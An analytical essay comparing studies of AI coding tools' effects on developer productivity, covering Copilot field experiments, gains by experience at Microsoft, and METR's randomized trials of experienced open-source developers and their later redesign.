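The most direct comparison doesn't support Demirer and colleagues' claim that their autocomplete estimate is consistent with the field experiments. They estimate a 36% rise in commits, which is just outside the 95% confidence interval of about −6% to 33% for the experiments' 13.55% rise. They cite the claimed consistency as support for their method.

Part of the gap comes from different ways of averaging. Suppose one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4, a rise of 100%, and another goes from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Demirer and colleagues would average the two percentages and report 55%, which describes the typical developer's experience. Cui and colleagues would divide the average gain by the average starting level and report 18%, which is the rise in the group's total output.

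The choice matters here because the least active quarter of autocomplete adopters increased their commits by 85%, while each of the other three quarters increased theirs by between 21% and 26%. In absolute terms, adopters gained about 3.5 commits a week on a starting average of 17.8, or roughly 20%, which is well within the range from the field experiments.

The results are loosely compatible, but at about 20% rather than 36%. By the same absolute measure, people who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI, gained 2.5 commits a week, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For pull requests, the 11% estimate from public GitHub data falls inside the experiments' interval of 6% to 46% but is less than half their estimate of 26%.

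## Gains by experience and the contrast with METR's trial

Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot helped less experienced developers more. They could check this only at Microsoft, which supplied hire dates and job levels, and they split its developers in three ways:

- by *tenure*: whether a developer had been at Microsoft for more or less than the median time when the trial began (the exact median is confidential but lies between two and four years)
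- by *level*: whether the developer held a junior or senior post
- by *earlier output*: whether the developer had completed more or fewer pull requests than the median before the trial

These groups only partly overlap. For example, a programmer with 20 years' experience who joined Microsoft in 2021 has short tenure, and a senior manager who rarely codes has low earlier output.

The table gives the preferred estimates of how adoption affected pull requests. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two groups' true gains were equal. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

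| Split | Less experienced half | More experienced half | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Earlier output | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Commits and builds follow the same pattern as pull requests. Commits rose 27% for short-tenure developers and 8% for long-tenure ones, while builds rose 35% and 9%. These results add little evidence, because someone who completes more pull requests usually makes more commits and runs more builds too.

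### Adoption and continued use

The evidence that newer staff were more likely to adopt Copilot is firmer. By the end of the data, 81.6% of short-tenure developers had adopted it, against 72.1% of long-tenure ones, a gap of 9.5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2. Junior developers were also more likely to adopt it than senior ones (79.2% against 74.4%). Developers with low earlier output adopted it faster at first, but by the end adoption was slightly higher among those with high earlier output.

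Short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using Copilot beyond the first month. Because people who stopped using it still count as adopters, some of the gap between 39% and 13% may come from long-tenure developers abandoning the tool. This can't explain the gap between junior and senior developers, since adopters at both levels were about equally likely to continue.

Developers with low earlier output accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.2% for the high-output group (p=0.01). The low-output developers may have found the suggestions more useful or checked them less carefully.

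### Why the pattern is only suggestive

Other estimates in the paper show a much sharper contrast. Being offered access raised pull requests by 15% among short-tenure developers and lowered them by 5% among long-tenure ones. Without weighting by week, the estimated effect of adoption was 31% for short-tenure developers and −18% for long-tenure ones. The p-values for both differences between the groups round to 0.00. Cui and colleagues warn that the effects of being offered access reflect both differences in adoption and differences in how Copilot affected its users.

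Differences in adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the two effects have opposite signs. The implied effects on adopters are also implausibly large for an autocomplete tool that developers can ignore. Microsoft's adoption gap averaged about 0.18 over the weeks in question, so a 15% rise across everyone offered access would mean adopters' output rose by about 83%. A 5% fall would mean long-tenure adopters' output dropped by more than a quarter.

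Ordinary learning on the job may account for part of the contrast. New hires usually get more done as they learn a company's code, with or without Copilot, so a fair test would compare new hires who were offered Copilot with new hires who weren't. Cui and colleagues estimate both groups' effects in a single regression and don't mention giving each group its own week fixed effects. If the groups share them, the regression partly compares new hires who were offered Copilot with longer-serving colleagues who weren't, and the new hires' normal improvement is counted as an effect of Copilot. The split by earlier output has a similar problem, since people who have had an unusually quiet period tend to do more afterwards anyway.

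In the unweighted analysis, the two groups' estimates have a correlation above 0.9. Estimates from separate comparison groups would be much less correlated, so shared week effects seem likely. The preferred estimates come from the same kind of regression, and the gaps between them may be too wide for the same reason.

Another weakness of the split by level is that the earliest job levels available date from 1 March 2023, six months into the trial, so anyone promoted during those months counts as senior. If Copilot helped people get promoted, it changed who was in each group.

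Dividing the developers into quarters gives a less tidy picture:

| Effect of adoption on pull requests | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tenure | 59% | 24% | 28% | −5% |
| By earlier output | 15% | 53% | 31% | 18% |

The gains broadly decline with tenure, and the longest-serving quarter of developers has a small estimated loss. When developers are grouped by earlier output instead, the least productive quarter gained the least, perhaps because it includes people who hardly write code. Each quarter has only about 380 developers, so all eight estimates are very imprecise.

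Results for other occupations are mixed. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI helped less skilled customer-support agents most, and one by Otis and colleagues in which the most productive entrepreneurs benefited more. Support agents handle similar queries, but entrepreneurs have to decide which questions to ask and which advice to follow, so those who already have good judgement may benefit more.

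Software developers are somewhere in between. Autocomplete can supply a standard snippet that a new hire would otherwise have to look up, but junior and senior developers also do different work, so a gap between them could come from their tasks as much as from their skill. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains for less active developers on GitHub, which is consistent with the Microsoft results, but this finding did not come from random assignment.

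### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial tested developers who knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

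Developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, each meant to take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. When AI was forbidden, they could not use any generative AI tools, including Copilot's autocomplete.

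The developers earned $150 an hour and reported how long each task took, including any changes after review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The estimate uses the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the difference is 34%.

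Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20%. This misjudgement helps explain how AI could slow them down even though they were free not to use it. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

### Putting the results on one scale

The field experiments measured tasks per week, and METR measured time per task. If working hours and task size stay fixed, tasks per week are inversely proportional to time per task. A developer who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79). A developer who takes 19% longer per task completes about 16% fewer tasks per hour (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84).

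| | Tasks completed in the same hours | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Field experiments, effect of adoption | 26% more (6% to 46% more) | 21% less (6% to 32% less) |
| METR's 2025 trial | 16% fewer (2% to 28% fewer) | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |

The field data don't include hours worked, so some of the extra pull requests could have come from longer days. If hours didn't change, the gap between these results and METR's is wider than the table suggests. Coding takes up only part of the week, so it would have to speed up by more than 26% to produce 26% more pull requests.

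### What could explain the difference

The studies differ in their developers, codebases, tools and measures, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause for their different results. However, some explanations are easier to test than others.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 26% gain in the field experiments and the 19% slowdown in METR's trial. On a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, the two estimates are about 3.5 standard errors apart. They are still about 2.3 standard errors apart if the unweighted field estimate of 18.73% is used instead of 26%. But both studies are noisy, so it is quite possible that the 26% is too high and the 19% slowdown is too large, in which case the true gap could be much smaller.

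METR's headline figure includes every task on which AI was allowed, even if the developer didn't use it, whereas the 26% applies only to developers who adopted Copilot. The closest equivalent in the field experiments is the effect of being offered access, which was 4.66% more pull requests, or about 4% less time for each. This is closer to METR's result, but it is still a speedup, while METR found a slowdown. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, METR's developers left AI unused on only 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it, and adjusting for those tasks would raise the estimated slowdown to about 23%.

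Experience may matter more. Newman (2025) argues in *Not So Fast* that the field experiments involved less experienced developers on a wider range of projects. The estimated 13% gain for Microsoft's long-tenure developers is only weak evidence against this explanation. Analysing half of Microsoft's sample separately would give a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the true effect for that half could be a loss as large as the one METR found. The small estimated loss for the longest-serving quarter fits Newman's explanation, but it too could easily be due to chance. The field experiments' results for the average developer clearly conflict with METR's trial, but their results for the most experienced developers do not.

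Familiarity with the code is a related explanation. Developers who know a codebase well often already know what to write, and can rely on undocumented knowledge that an AI model lacks. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks the developers knew more about, although they caution that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks. Tenure at Microsoft is a poor measure of familiarity, because a long-serving employee may have recently changed teams. The age of the code is a less convincing explanation, since most Microsoft developers also maintain long-lived products.

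The tools may have mattered too. A developer can dismiss a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second. With chat and agents, she has to write a request, wait for a result and then check a larger piece of code. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning them up and another 4% waiting. Autocomplete could therefore have helped in 2022 while chat and agents slowed people down in early 2025. Neither study can test this, because neither compared autocomplete with the other tools, and METR's trial allowed or forbade them all together.

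METR objects that AI can raise the number of pull requests without more work getting done, in which case the field estimate would be too high. Newman adds that developers in the field experiments defined their tasks after learning whether they had Copilot. Those with Copilot could have favoured routine work that autocomplete handles well, and so completed more pull requests even if Copilot didn't help with harder tasks.

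A May 2026 note by METR (2026) explains the economics of this kind of substitution. Time saved on the tasks people did before AI understates the gain in the value of their work, because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. Time saved on the tasks they choose once they have AI overstates the gain, because they might never have attempted some of those tasks without it. METR's trial is closer to measuring time saved on the old tasks, though its developers chose their task lists knowing that they could use AI on about half. Substitution could explain why the field estimate is higher, but not why METR's developers slowed down.

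### METR's later results

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

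Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these results unreliable and think they probably understate the time saved. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a task would take 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. If a developer leaves it off the list for fear of being assigned to do it without AI, the trial misses one of the largest savings.

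METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

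An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. It found a saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The overall figure rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these would have had some of the largest gains. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large saving, so the 20% figure is more an illustration than an estimate.

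The second trial also helps test whether the age and size of the codebases caused the original slowdown. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more if that explanation were right. Their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers', but the confidence intervals overlap and the missing tasks could have affected each group differently.

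METR has since turned to other methods. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that these answers are accurate because developers in its first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

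In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, the overall gain under a standard economic model would be 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times. METR warns that new code may be wordier or less important than old code, much the same objection it had raised to counting pull requests.

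METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, includes no new trial comparing developers with and without AI up to mid-November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of that month, describes a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from holding back tasks they don't want to do without AI. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the improvement from one model to the next and can't replace the 19% figure.
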